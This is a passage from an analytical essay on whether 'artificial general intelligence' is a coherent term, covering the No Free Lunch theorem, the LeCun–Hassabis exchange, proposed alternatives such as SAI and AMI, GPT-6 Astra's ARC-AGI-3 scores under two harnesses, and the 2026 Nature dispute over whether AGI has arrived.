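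This depends on counting all eight labellings equally. Suppose instead that the two labellings in which all three points match have a weight of 1/4 each, and the other six have 1/12 each. Repeater is now right 2/3 of the time and Reverser 1/3. When some problems count for more than others, a learner whose assumptions suit those problems can beat its rivals.

Legg and Hutter's measure weights problems unequally, halving an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity, so the theorem doesn't refute it. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that an approach that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. But an agent doesn't have to divide its energy evenly. If the weights of the environments ran 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first ten would carry 1,023/1,024 of the total, and an agent could ignore the rest with little effect on its score. The weights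 in the actual formula are different, but their total is also finite, so some finite set of environments carries nearly all of it. That set may still be far too large for any real machine to master. This would make high scores hard to reach, but it wouldn't make the definition incoherent, because Legg and Hutter set no passing score.

LeCun drew a broader conclusion from the theorem when he told Manyika that "There can never be a completely general intelligence". That seems right if "completely general" means good at every possible problem. But it is true of every learner, living or artificial, so it isn't evidence that humans in particular are specialised.

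His other example in that interview is the General Problem Solver, a program Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote in the 1950s. The idea was that if a program can check whether a proposed solution is correct, it can solve the problem by searching for one that passes. But the search often takes impossibly long. A round trip through 10 cities has 181,440 possible routes, and one through 20 cities has about 61 quadrillion. Goldfeder and colleagues make the same point about planning, which becomes intractable in the worst case. They concede that planning can still work in practice, and conclude that there is no reason to expect broad generality to take little computation. This is a better argument than the one from No Free Lunch, which depends on averaging over strange problems, since people do care about routes and plans. But it is an argument about how much computation generality requires,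 and it leaves open how much breadth a given amount of computation could provide.

### The exchange with Hassabis

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X to LeCun's December podcast. He called LeCun "just plain incorrect" and said he was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. Hassabis accepted the practical lesson of No Free Lunch, that any finite system has to specialise to some extent around the problems it learns from, but he didn't think this made such a system any less general.

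Hassabis's distinction between general and universal intelligence challenges the unstated premise that general intelligence must be universal. If it needn't be, then human specialisation doesn't show that humans lack general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that they haven't confused the two. They use "universal intelligence" in Legg and Hutter's sense, and they read Hassabis as using "general intelligence" to mean the ability to adapt to any computable task given time and resources. They say that humans have neither.

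They read him this way because he also appealed to Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any step-by-step procedure. According to The Decoder, Hassabis wrote that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and AI foundation models are approximate Turing machines. This is a reply to the premise that evolution specialised human abilities. If he is right, evolution produced brains that can in principle learn anything computable, whatever abilities it selected for.

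I don't think he needed this argument, and it would be a weak basis for calling people general. A home computer with unlimited memory is also a Turing machine, so it is as general as a person in this sense. Being able to run any program is different from being able to learn one, because somebody or something has to find the program first.

Hassabis's remark about chess is more persuasive. He wrote that Carlsen may not play perfectly, but it is amazing that people invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This also addresses the premise about evolution, with evidence of breadth that Carlsen's results against computers don't provide. It somewhat weakens the premise about unimaginable tasks too, since people can evidently conceive of more tasks than they once could.

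The paper's answer to the Turing-machine argument is that real people have finite memory, time and attention. Even if brains are approximately Turing machines, which Goldfeder and colleagues think is far from obvious, people can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". LeCun had given Fridman the calculation behind a claim of this kind. Suppose that a brain has to recognise a pattern in the signals from the optic nerve. A function assigns yes or no to every possible input. With two fibres there are 4 possible inputs and so 2⁴, or 16, possible functions. With five fibres there are 32 inputs and more than 4 billion functions. With a million fibres the numbers are

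$$2^{1{,}000{,}000} \text{ inputs} \quad \text{and} \quad 2^{\,2^{1{,}000{,}000}} \text{ functions.}$$

In the interview, LeCun mistakenly gives the first of these numbers as the number of functions, which enormously understates his case. Suppose, for illustration, that 10¹⁵ bits could describe everything that distinguishes one brain from another. Together, brains could then compute at most 2 to the power of 10¹⁵ different functions. That exponent has 16 digits, while the exponent in the number of possible functions has 301,030 digits.

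So the sliver is tiny, but it would be about as tiny for a computer the size of a planet, so the calculation can't show that people are more specialised than anything else. It also counts every function equally, as No Free Lunch does, and nearly all of these functions are lists of yes and no with no pattern. If there is structure in the gas that people can't perceive, the functions that capture it belong to the small minority with a pattern. Breadth depends on how much of that minority people can learn, which the calculation doesn't measure.

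### Broad or universal

In ordinary English, "general" usually means broad, not universal. Human intelligence is general in this sense compared with a chess program, which is the contrast Goertzel and Pennachin wanted when they chose the name. Chollet says human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, which Goldfeder and colleagues call a contradiction in terms. It isn't one, because breadth comes in degrees.

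They anticipate the objection that this is only semantics, and answer that words matter a great deal when they describe the end goal of a whole field. They argue that believing humans are general obscures how anyone could build such an intelligence and encourages researchers to imitate people, which they consider far too limited a goal. These may be good reasons to choose a different goal, but they don't make the word "general" false.

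LeCun's argument has some force even on the ordinary meaning of "general", because whether something is broad depends on what it is compared with. AI systems already do useful work that no unaided person can do, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. The more such work there is, the smaller the human share of useful tasks looks. Someone who hears "general" might assume that an AGI could do all of this work, but definitions based on human abilities require none of it. "Human-level AI" would avoid that misunderstanding. AGI is therefore a somewhat misleading name for what those definitions describe, though not a false one.

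### Three tests of a definition

Goldfeder and colleagues think a useful definition has to pass three tests. It must be feasible, so that building the thing is possible in theory. It must be consistent, so that if it claims to be general, it really is general "in a meaningful way". And it must be assessable, with clear subgoals and a clear measure of progress. They apply these tests to seven entries and give one fault for each, while noting that some have more than one:

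| Definition | Fault | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not consistent | Human cognition isn't general |
| OpenAI's wording, credited to Morris and colleagues | Not consistent | It covers only tasks of economic worth |
| Hassabis: nearly any cognitive task that people can do | Not consistent | It is limited to humans and to cognitive tasks |
| Chollet | Not consistent | He admits that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense |
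| Morris and colleagues | Not feasible | Finite resources don't allow such breadth of performance |
| Legg and Hutter | Not feasible | Finite resources don't allow strong ability in all computable environments |
| OpenAI's wording, credited to OpenAI | Not assessable | Testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks |

OpenAI's definition, which refers to "most economically valuable work", appears twice, credited to a different source and criticised for a different fault each time. It could have both faults, but the first attribution is wrong, because Morris and colleagues were reviewing OpenAI's definition and went on to criticise it. The objection to their own definition is also weak. That definition requires good performance on most of a wide range of tasks that people already do, and finite resources don't rule that out.

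A deeper problem is that no definition of general intelligence could pass both the feasibility and consistency tests. A definition that covers every task isn't feasible, and one that covers only some tasks isn't consistent. Even a general hospital would fail one of them. The tests give this result only because they are based on the assumption that "general" means universal, so they aren't independent evidence that the existing definitions misuse the word.

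The assessability test doesn't depend on that assumption and is the most useful of the three. It is reasonable to ask how anyone would tell whether a system outperforms people at most valuable work, but a term may be accurate even if its definition is hard to apply.

### The proposed replacements

LeCun has supported several other names, and they don't all refer to the same thing. By October 2024 Meta was using "advanced machine intelligence", or AMI, which its researchers pronounce like *ami*, French for "friend", according to Language Log. LeCun told Manyika that AMI means the kind of intelligence found in animals and people, and that it needn't reach the human level. A machine with the abilities of a clever dog could therefore count as AMI but not as AGI. In the same interview he said he prefers "artificial super intelligence" for advanced intelligence, because using that term requires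 no assumptions about the nature of human intelligence.

AMI is now also the name of a company, AMI Labs, where LeCun is executive chairman. Its chief executive, Alexandre Lebrun, has also rejected the term AGI, according to 商傳媒's *AI 術語定義掀論戰 AMI Labs 執行長籲捨「AGI」炒作* (2026). The Taiwanese report suggests that this stance may help the company present itself as putting science first.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" (SAI). A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human domain. They measure SAI by how quickly a system acquires new skills. This emphasis on learning extends beyond critics of AGI. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, also thinks current models lack the ability to learn from experience, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity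 in the foothills of the singularity*.

The case for SAI rests on the advantages of specialisation. An AI model that learns several tasks at once can become worse at each because they compete for its capacity, though related tasks can also help one another. AlphaFold, which transformed protein structure prediction, was built for that task alone. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore say that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the one that folds laundry. This seems at odds with a definition that requires the ability to learn any human task, unless SAI describes a learner that can produce a separate specialist for each job. Goldfeder and colleagues also accept that one broad system might match the specialists if it contained specialised parts, which greatly weakens the case against building broad systems.

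SAI meets the paper's own criteria only moderately well. Its supporters say it is feasible because the system has to be able to learn the tasks, not do them all from the start. That helps, but No Free Lunch is a theorem about learning, so it applies to SAI as much as to anything else. Limiting SAI to human tasks and useful ones avoids the problem, but Goldfeder and colleagues call other definitions inconsistent when they are limited to a subset of tasks. SAI is also very demanding. Exceeding people at any task they can do is much harder than matching the median skilled adult at most tasks, which is all that Morris and colleagues require for Competent AGI.

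SAI passes the consistency test, because the term doesn't imply generality. But Goldfeder and colleagues hold "adaptable" to a looser standard than "general". They say that people have an "incredible ability to adapt" within the range of tasks they evolved for. If that limited range doesn't stop people from being adaptable, it is hard to see why it stops their intelligence from being general.

Learning speed can be measured, but the result depends on which tasks are chosen and how much each counts. Suppose one system learns to plan delivery routes in 1 hour and to read X-rays in 100, while another needs 20 hours for each. If both tasks count equally, the second system is faster, averaging 20 hours against 50.5. If route planning counts for nine-tenths, the first is faster, averaging 10.9 hours against 20. The choice should depend on utility, which Goldfeder and colleagues leave undefined,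 saying that the exact definition is largely separate from their argument. To establish that a system can exceed people at any human task, testers would also need an ever-growing set of tasks, which was a problem with OpenAI's wording too.

Measuring speed alone also rewards a system for what it already knows. A system that started with nearly complete knowledge of chess would seem to learn the game almost instantly. Chollet's definition accounts for built-in knowledge and practice. Goldfeder and colleagues say that their definition is closest to his, but that they differ from him in refusing to call such an intelligence general and in rejecting human intelligence as the benchmark for progress.

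## Whether general intelligence is a single property

LeCun objects that human intelligence is too narrow to count as general. Other critics reject the phrase "general intelligence" altogether because they think people and machines have many separate abilities, with no single property behind them that a system could have or lack. If they are right, the term AGI may be a misnomer for another reason, since it describes a machine version of something that doesn't exist.

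### Phlogiston and word processors

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, compares general intelligence with phlogiston and the aether. Eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston, and nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether. Scientists dropped both ideas once they had better explanations. 4 gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025) quotes a post in which Vallor calls general intelligence an "outmoded scientific concept that does not refer to anything real". She wants people to stop asking when AGI will arrive and ask instead which "cluster of intelligent capabilities" people and the planet need but don't yet have.

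Her comparison works well against anyone who uses general intelligence to explain or predict something, as chemists used phlogiston. For example, someone might argue that a machine that wins mathematics competitions must have general intelligence, and so will soon be able to run a hospital. This argument assumes that both abilities have a common cause. If they don't, winning competitions is little evidence that the machine will be able to run a hospital. Chollet's definition is the most vulnerable of the main definitions to this objection, because he treats intelligence as what produces skill.

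Most of the other definitions only summarise what a system can do, and a summary doesn't need a common cause. A family's wealth is real, for example, even though it is only the sum of its house, savings and pension. OpenAI's definition, based on "most economically valuable work", is a summary of this kind. It may be vague, but it can't turn out to refer to nothing, as "phlogiston" did.

The science blog 4 gravitons defends AGI along similar lines. It agrees with Vallor that general intelligence is a mirage as a scientific goal, but not as a product, and compares it with a word processor. Processing words involves many abilities, some of which typewriters had long before computers, and others that people still earn a living from. But everybody knows what a word processor is, and word processors transformed secretarial work without doing all of it. AGI could similarly be a technology that does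 enough mental tasks to make hiring people for them uneconomic.

A software company can list what its word processor does, but there is no agreed list for AGI, which weakens the comparison. The blog's answer is that many intellectual tasks "do seem to come bundled together", but it gives no evidence for this. Whether it is true of machines matters a great deal to the dispute.

### Attempts to write the list

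The AI researcher Julian Togelius tried to write such a list in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading* (2025) and gave up. He says a central argument of his own short book, *Artificial General Intelligence*, is that AGI can't be defined. If AGI means solving every problem, it is impossible. If it means being good at the kind of thinking people are good at, someone has to decide whether that includes falling in love, tying shoelaces or making a carbonara.

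His best attempt is a system that could do about 90% of economically important tasks, apart from physical ones, after a brief instruction, and could match an average professional on quality, speed and cost. He then rejects it because the economy keeps changing. Monks once copied manuscripts for a living, and typesetting and checking spelling were once jobs too. There are three ways to deal with this, and he dislikes them all:

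- **Let the list follow the economy.** People stop being paid for whatever machines take over, so the target keeps moving. Taken literally, he says, this means that humanity has already reached AGI several times.
- **Freeze the list at a certain date.** AGI would then mean one thing in January 2025 and another a year later.
- **Include all future tasks.** Nobody could test a system without waiting decades to see what those tasks turned out to be.

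It doesn't follow that AGI has already arrived several times, because the printing press took over only one mental task, and no single machine has ever done 90% of the non-physical work of its time. Freezing the list of tasks also works better than Togelius allows. Economists periodically revise the basket of goods they use to measure inflation, and the measure is still useful. "An AI system that could do 90% of the desk work of January 2025" is a clear target for prediction, and Togelius concedes that it sounds like a viable definition of something. He has shown that no definition of AGI based on work is timeless, which is a much weaker conclusion than that AGI can't be defined.

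His better complaint is that people who hear that AGI will arrive in a certain year tend to imagine a single thing, a single quantity of intelligence, and a world divided into before and after. He says anyone may argue for these ideas, but they should do so openly and not "smuggle them in via terminology".

### One scale or many abilities

In an essay for *Science*, Melanie Mitchell (2024) contrasted how AI practitioners think about intelligence with how people who study minds do. Practitioners often describe it as an agent's ability to maximise a reward or achieve a goal. On this view, intelligence is a single quantity that engineers can simply increase, and some practitioners predict that a machine that improved its own software would soon be thousands or millions of times more intelligent than people.

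Mitchell writes that most cognitive scientists would deny that intelligence lies on a single scale. They see it as "a complex integration of general and specialized capabilities", mostly adapted to a particular way of life. Many also doubt that anyone can separate the mental part of intelligence from the body and from other people. Understanding and learning from others probably contributes more to a person's success than "optimization power" does.

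If they are right, the prediction about self-improving machines is much less secure, because a machine could score higher overall without getting better at redesigning itself. But Mitchell's description doesn't support Vallor's stronger claim that general intelligence refers to nothing real. It includes general capabilities alongside specialised ones, and Mitchell says cognitive science has no rigorous definition of general intelligence and no consensus on how far people have it.

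### When definitions come apart

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, thinks AGI was once a useful term but no longer is. She doesn't object to all vague concepts, and gives love, life and justice as examples of useful ones. She describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas, and for years AI was so far from all of them that the differences hardly mattered. "Towards London" is a good enough direction for someone in Edinburgh, but not for someone already in London looking for a particular street.

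In her view, the change was that AI capabilities turned out to be very uneven. Suppose one person's definition of AGI requires expert programming, another's requires learning new skills as quickly as people do, and a third's requires running an office for a year without help. If these abilities improved together, one machine would meet all three definitions at about the same time. But if machines reached them in 2026, 2032 and 2040, the three people could know all the same facts and still disagree for fourteen years about whether AGI had arrived.

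People do seem to disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Toner points to serious people who said it had in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others said it was at least a decade away. She suggests naming specific milestones instead, such as AI that does all AI research, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. Her argument depends only on AI's abilities being uneven, so it would hold even if general intelligence were real.

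### GPT-6 Astra and the two harnesses

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a good test of Toner's argument because people soon reached very different verdicts on it. The most careful verdict came from ARC Prize, which develops the successors to Chollet's ARC puzzles. Its latest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out what their actions do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games.

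A language model can't play a game by itself. It needs a harness, which is the software that describes the state of the game to the model, carries out the model's moves, and determines what it can remember from one move to the next. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra kept only the notes that it chose to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness used features that OpenAI had designed for its models. These preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each setting for how much the model reasons:

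| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The figures people usually quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in each column and come from different settings. At the "high" setting the gap is larger, 54.8% against 99.9%. Changing the reasoning effort made a large difference with the Standard harness and almost none with the other. This suggests that Astra was held back mainly by losing its earlier thoughts, not by an inability to work out the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, but Sol solved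 all six levels when OpenAI's harness let it keep its reasoning.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* discounts the 99.9% because of the gap. That is only partly fair, since the extra features preserve the model's own reasoning and don't tell it how to play. Imagine a chess player who forgets everything after each move except what she has written on a card. If she got her memory back and started winning, we would still say she had won the games. Because of the gap, though, anyone who calls Astra AGI should specify whether they mean the model alone or the model with particular software around it. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games even with the Standard harness.

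ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". To measure efficiency, it had about 500 members of the public play the games and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than this on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines, and it acknowledged that this did not hold for Astra.

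It still didn't claim that Astra was AGI, because "any skill" covers far more than these games, which have fixed rules and definite goals. It had already said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it wasn't changing its standard.

Counting actions measures how much practice Astra needed in a game, but not how much it had learned beforehand or how much computation it used, which matter more to some researchers. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and have read far less, yet learn and reason better. By this standard, Astra is far from AGI no matter how few actions it needs. Its 99.9% run cost about $19,000, whereas ARC Prize estimates that the energy a participant's brain uses in a 90-minute session would cost about 0.6 cents as electricity.

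### Who says that AGI has arrived

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" and then welcomed them to "the AGI era". Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that when journalists asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In Siegler's view, AGI has become a marketing term. Caporal reports in *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived".

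The AGI Society, which runs the annual AGI conferences, examined both statements in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. It compares Astra with many tests that researchers have proposed. Turing's imitation game, for example, requires a machine to converse like a person, while the Lovelace Test requires it to create something that its designers can't explain from its design. For these two tests, the paper uses evidence from earlier GPT models. Gary Marcus responded to Huang with a list of ten very different tasks that he had drawn up with Miles Brundage. They would take success at eight as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

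The comparison also includes Astra's benchmark results, such as 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (a set of extremely hard mathematics problems), 72.6% on a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Designers can make a benchmark as hard as they like, so these percentages aren't on a common scale, and the spread doesn't by itself prove that Astra's abilities are uneven.

The AGI Society's most useful warning is against adding up the achievements of different systems. Around the time of these statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. Someone who credited both achievements to "OpenAI's AI" would be describing something more capable than Astra.

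Other researchers meant different things by AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Musser that we got AGI "when we started to have language". He and Peter Norvig had argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in Noema, that early language models resembled ENIAC, the slow, unreliable 1945 machine that was still the first general-purpose computer. Goertzel, who had tried Astra, told Musser that it worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark.

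In November 2026, Ethan Mollick tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he calls it "almost" AGI. He defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. Fable planned a business that would have impressed him if it had come from a team of MBA students. It also wrote a research paper with a clever design, but the paper ran to 182 pages because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Its first version of a website about a W. H. Auden literature course was accurate but joyless. The fixes took minutes, but Fable hadn't noticed the problems itself.

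| Verdict | What it assumes AGI must do |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize: no claim that Astra is AGI | Learn any human skill as efficiently as people |
| Brockman and Huang: AGI has arrived | Neither specified this |
| Agüera y Arcas: AGI came with language models | Handle an open-ended range of tasks, even badly |
| Bach: today's models don't qualify | Learn and reason well from little text and computation |
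| Goertzel: Astra lacks a creative spark | Be original |
| Mollick: Fable 5.2 is almost AGI | Match most experts at most computer-based intellectual tasks |

These verdicts hardly contradict one another, because Astra could have mastered ARC Prize's games, been trained on far more text than Bach would like and shown no originality at the same time. Toner predicted this kind of mixed result.

She recommended "superintelligence" as a replacement in some contexts because superintelligence was still far enough away for a vague term to be harmless. Elon Musk announced on 22 November that superintelligence had arrived. Two days earlier, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), an Anthropic researcher had said that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. LeCun replied to Musk that machines still can't drive in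 all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. The two men were again discussing different abilities, so "superintelligence" may be becoming as vague as "AGI".

By December the latest frontier model was GPT-6.2 Astra. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi judged that it had the intelligence but had become less useful in many ways. He mostly kept using an older Anthropic model. If he is right, a developer can improve some abilities while making others worse, which is hard to describe on a single scale.

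### The dispute in *Nature*

The fullest argument that AGI is already here came out seven months before Astra. In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that language models already have general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes much of their reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

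1. People have general intelligence.
2. We attribute it to other people because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
3. We should judge machines by the same standard.
4. Language models show enough breadth and depth to meet it.

Chen and his colleagues define breadth as abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth as strong performance in each. They take people as the clearest example of sufficient breadth and depth. Erika Johnson, who described the article for their university, explains that they grade the evidence in three tiers, from lowest to highest: adequate conversation; expert performance, such as winning olympiad gold medals and solving PhD-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary discovery. They think that the models had reached the first two tiers, and that requiring the third would exclude nearly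 everybody.

They also think critics hold machines to standards they don't apply to people. For example, people have false memories, so inventing facts shouldn't disqualify a machine. They don't think intelligence requires acting unprompted either, since the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even if it spoke only when asked a question.

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of a reply that Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published in *Nature*, objects that benchmarks measure narrow skills under controlled conditions. Developers can train models for the tests, and a model that does well on them may fail when conditions change slightly. They say that AGI originally meant flexible, reliable competence in unfamiliar situations. In a passage quoted in New Savanna's *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), they add that current systems lack persistent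 goals and depend on people to set up and correct their work.

The two sides partly mean different things by AGI, since Chen and his colleagues require neither autonomy nor great reliability. Agreeing on a definition wouldn't end the dispute, because both sides already think general intelligence includes the ability to handle a wide range of problems. They disagree about whether test results show that machines have this ability. If a person passes a law exam, we expect her to cope with a conversation about an unusual contract. Chen and his colleagues think success on a test is equally good evidence of wider ability in a machine, while Quattrociocchi and his co-authors reject this inference.

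The reply often presents this as a choice between behaviour and the processes behind it. Its examples include pigeons that learned to pick out photographs containing people, even among ones they hadn't seen before, without any sign of abstract reasoning. Another is a study in which language models often reached the same verdicts as people on the reliability of news sources. When the evidence was mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, but the models remained confident. Misplaced confidence is a real weakness, but it is also behaviour, and a test could easily include it. The evidence supports testing machines more widely, but it doesn't show that behaviour is the wrong thing to test.

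Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, another letter to *Nature*, rejects the comparison with people more directly. He argues that nobody fully understands how human minds work, whereas engineers built language models to predict the next piece of text, and this known mechanism is enough to explain what they do. He would accept that a machine had general intelligence only if its known mechanism couldn't fully account for its behaviour. This test seems too strict. No machine whose workings we understood could pass it, because a machine's mechanism accounts for everything it does, and people would fail it too if neuroscientists fully explained how human minds work.

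The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better argument in the comments at Daily Nous. A giant table listing a good reply to every possible message could hold a perfect conversation, but nobody would call it intelligent. We infer that other people are intelligent partly because we know they have brains like ours, so the same behaviour can be weaker evidence in a machine. This is right, and it undermines the case for judging machines by behaviour alone because we judge people by behaviour. But a machine's behaviour can still be good evidence of intelligence. A model that solves new problems isn't looking up answers somebody wrote for it, so the table is a poor guide to what such a model can do.

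Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, argues that using the same tests to build a system and to evaluate it is circular, which makes the scores weak evidence of ability. ARC-AGI-3 partly avoids this problem because its games are unfamiliar and Astra had to discover their rules for itself. Astra's results are therefore better evidence of flexibility than results from the conversation tests that Chen and his colleagues relied on, though only for small, self-contained games.

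None of this answers Vallor. Chen and his colleagues say it is coherent to hold that general intelligence doesn't exist even in people. But as the philosopher Kenny Easwaran noticed, they then set that view aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI. *Turing cycles* (2026) argues that they also switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI". This matters because some definitions of AGI, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, also require autonomy.

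### Do abilities come in bundles?

Psychologists have a good reason for talking about general intelligence in people. When a large group takes a range of mental tests, those who do well on one tend to do well on the others, even if the tests look different. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a statistical method called factor analysis, and they call the common factor g. Togelius objects that g is only a product of the tests they use, and that other tests would give a different measure. He is right that the exact measure depends on the tests, but the correlation between test results still needs an explanation.

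Scores on different mental tests can be positively correlated without a single general ability. Suppose the mind consists of ten independent abilities, which vary equally from person to person, and every test draws equally on a random six of them. Any two tests must share at least two abilities, and on average they share 3.6. The correlation between two tests is the number of shared abilities divided by six, so it is never below 0.33 and averages 0.6. Factor analysis would find a strong common factor in these scores, even though none of the ten abilities is general.

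A cluster like this could still be worth naming. Doctors talk about physical fitness, although strength and stamina differ, because fit people tend to have both. If human mental abilities are correlated, "general intelligence" is a reasonable name for the cluster, and someone's results on a few tests partly predict their results on others. Vallor's comparison with phlogiston would then be too harsh, at least for people.

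The correlation holds among people, who have similar brains and often go to similar schools, but it may not hold for machines. Mitchell recalls that scholars once expected a machine to need general human-level intelligence to beat people at chess, translate between languages or hold a conversation. Those predictions were wrong, though they would have made sense if machines' abilities went together the way people's do.

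Language models may be better evidence than chess programs that general intelligence is a single property. Agüera y Arcas suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains much broader abilities. People with brain damage can lose their language and still do mathematics, but he sees no clean separation between language and reasoning in these models. The scores Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 partly fit this view. They rose in seven of ten domains from the first model to the second, but stayed the same in the other three, and two models are a very small sample.

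Even a strong correlation between abilities across models might come from what their developers chose to work on. A company that works on mathematics, coding and image recognition at the same time will release models that improve at all three. The correlation is then a poor guide to tasks the company hasn't worked on, which matter most for deciding whether a system is general. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that surprising errors don't by themselves show that an AI system lacks outstanding general intelligence, and that excellent results on an IQ test don't show that it has broad abilities beyond such tests.

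If abilities don't come in reliable bundles, any claim that a machine is general has to specify the tasks. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that this is unavoidable. He measures generality as average performance on tasks drawn from a stated distribution:

$$\mathcal{G}_{\mu}(A;B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}[\Pi(\tau, A; B)]$$

Here $A$ is the system, $B$ is its budget of time, computation and other resources, $\mu$ is the mix of tasks, $\tau$ is one task drawn from that mix, and $\Pi$ is the system's performance on that task. As with learning speed, the result depends on how much each kind of task counts.

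Majumdar also argues that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as AGI. Suppose a system scores 0.95 on short assignments and 0.2 on projects that last for months, and that AGI requires a score of at least 0.9 on at least 90% of tasks. The system passes if exactly 90% of the tasks are short but fails if 89% are, even though its average falls only from 0.875 to 0.8675. This is a good reason to distrust yes-or-no verdicts, but not to think that generality is unreal, because any sharp threshold has the same effect, even one for a plainly real property such as height.

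Researchers could measure how strongly machines' abilities correlate by giving many models, from different developers, a wide range of tests that none of the developers had prepared for. If scores on some of the tests predicted scores on the rest, "general intelligence" would describe a real cluster of abilities in machines, and Chen and his colleagues would be justified in inferring wider ability from tests. If they did not, a list of what each system can do would be more useful than a verdict on whether it is AGI.

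## AGI as a research goal, a contract term and a policy threshold

Whether the term AGI does harm is easiest to judge one use at a time, because a vague word may do little damage in one use and a great deal in another. Researchers have adopted AGI as a goal, OpenAI and Microsoft wrote it into a contract, and a government could use it to decide when new rules take effect.

### As a research goal

In *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and fifteen colleagues argue that AGI is a poor goal for the field as a whole. They describe six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good goals, and say that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

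They call one trap the Illusion of Consensus, in which people share a word but want different things. Researchers who study fairness in software have learned to watch for this, because some mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible. Similarly, two laboratories could both say they are working towards AGI when one wants robots that do manual work and the other wants a program that writes research papers.

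Supercharging Bad Science is the trap of making claims too vague to test. In one case, researchers described a model's ability to link objects with their visual surroundings as evidence of "imagination". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to using such a word without asking whether the model's ability matches human imagination. They also complain that researchers often explore freely and then present their findings as if they had set out to test them. This is easier to do when the original goal is vaguer.

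Presuming Value-Neutrality means treating a choice about values as purely technical. The paper's example is Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, a formula that gives simpler environments more weight, whether or not anybody cares about them. A formula that gave extra weight to nursing would rank machines differently, and we can't use mathematics to decide which ranking to prefer.

In a Goal Lottery, luck or incentives decide which goals researchers pursue. Deep learning revived in the 2010s partly because chips that do many calculations in parallel happened to be widely available. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also count OpenAI's economic definition of AGI as an example, because they think commercial incentives explain its appeal better than scientific merit does.

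Generality Debt is the habit of promising that a system will be general to put off deciding what it is for. Engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it, which is impossible for a system meant to work in any environment. The remaining trap, Normalized Exclusion, is leaving out experts from other fields and the people a technology affects. The paper's example is image-recognition software that mistook Black people for gorillas. The press reported the problem in 2015, and it was still occurring more than eight years later.

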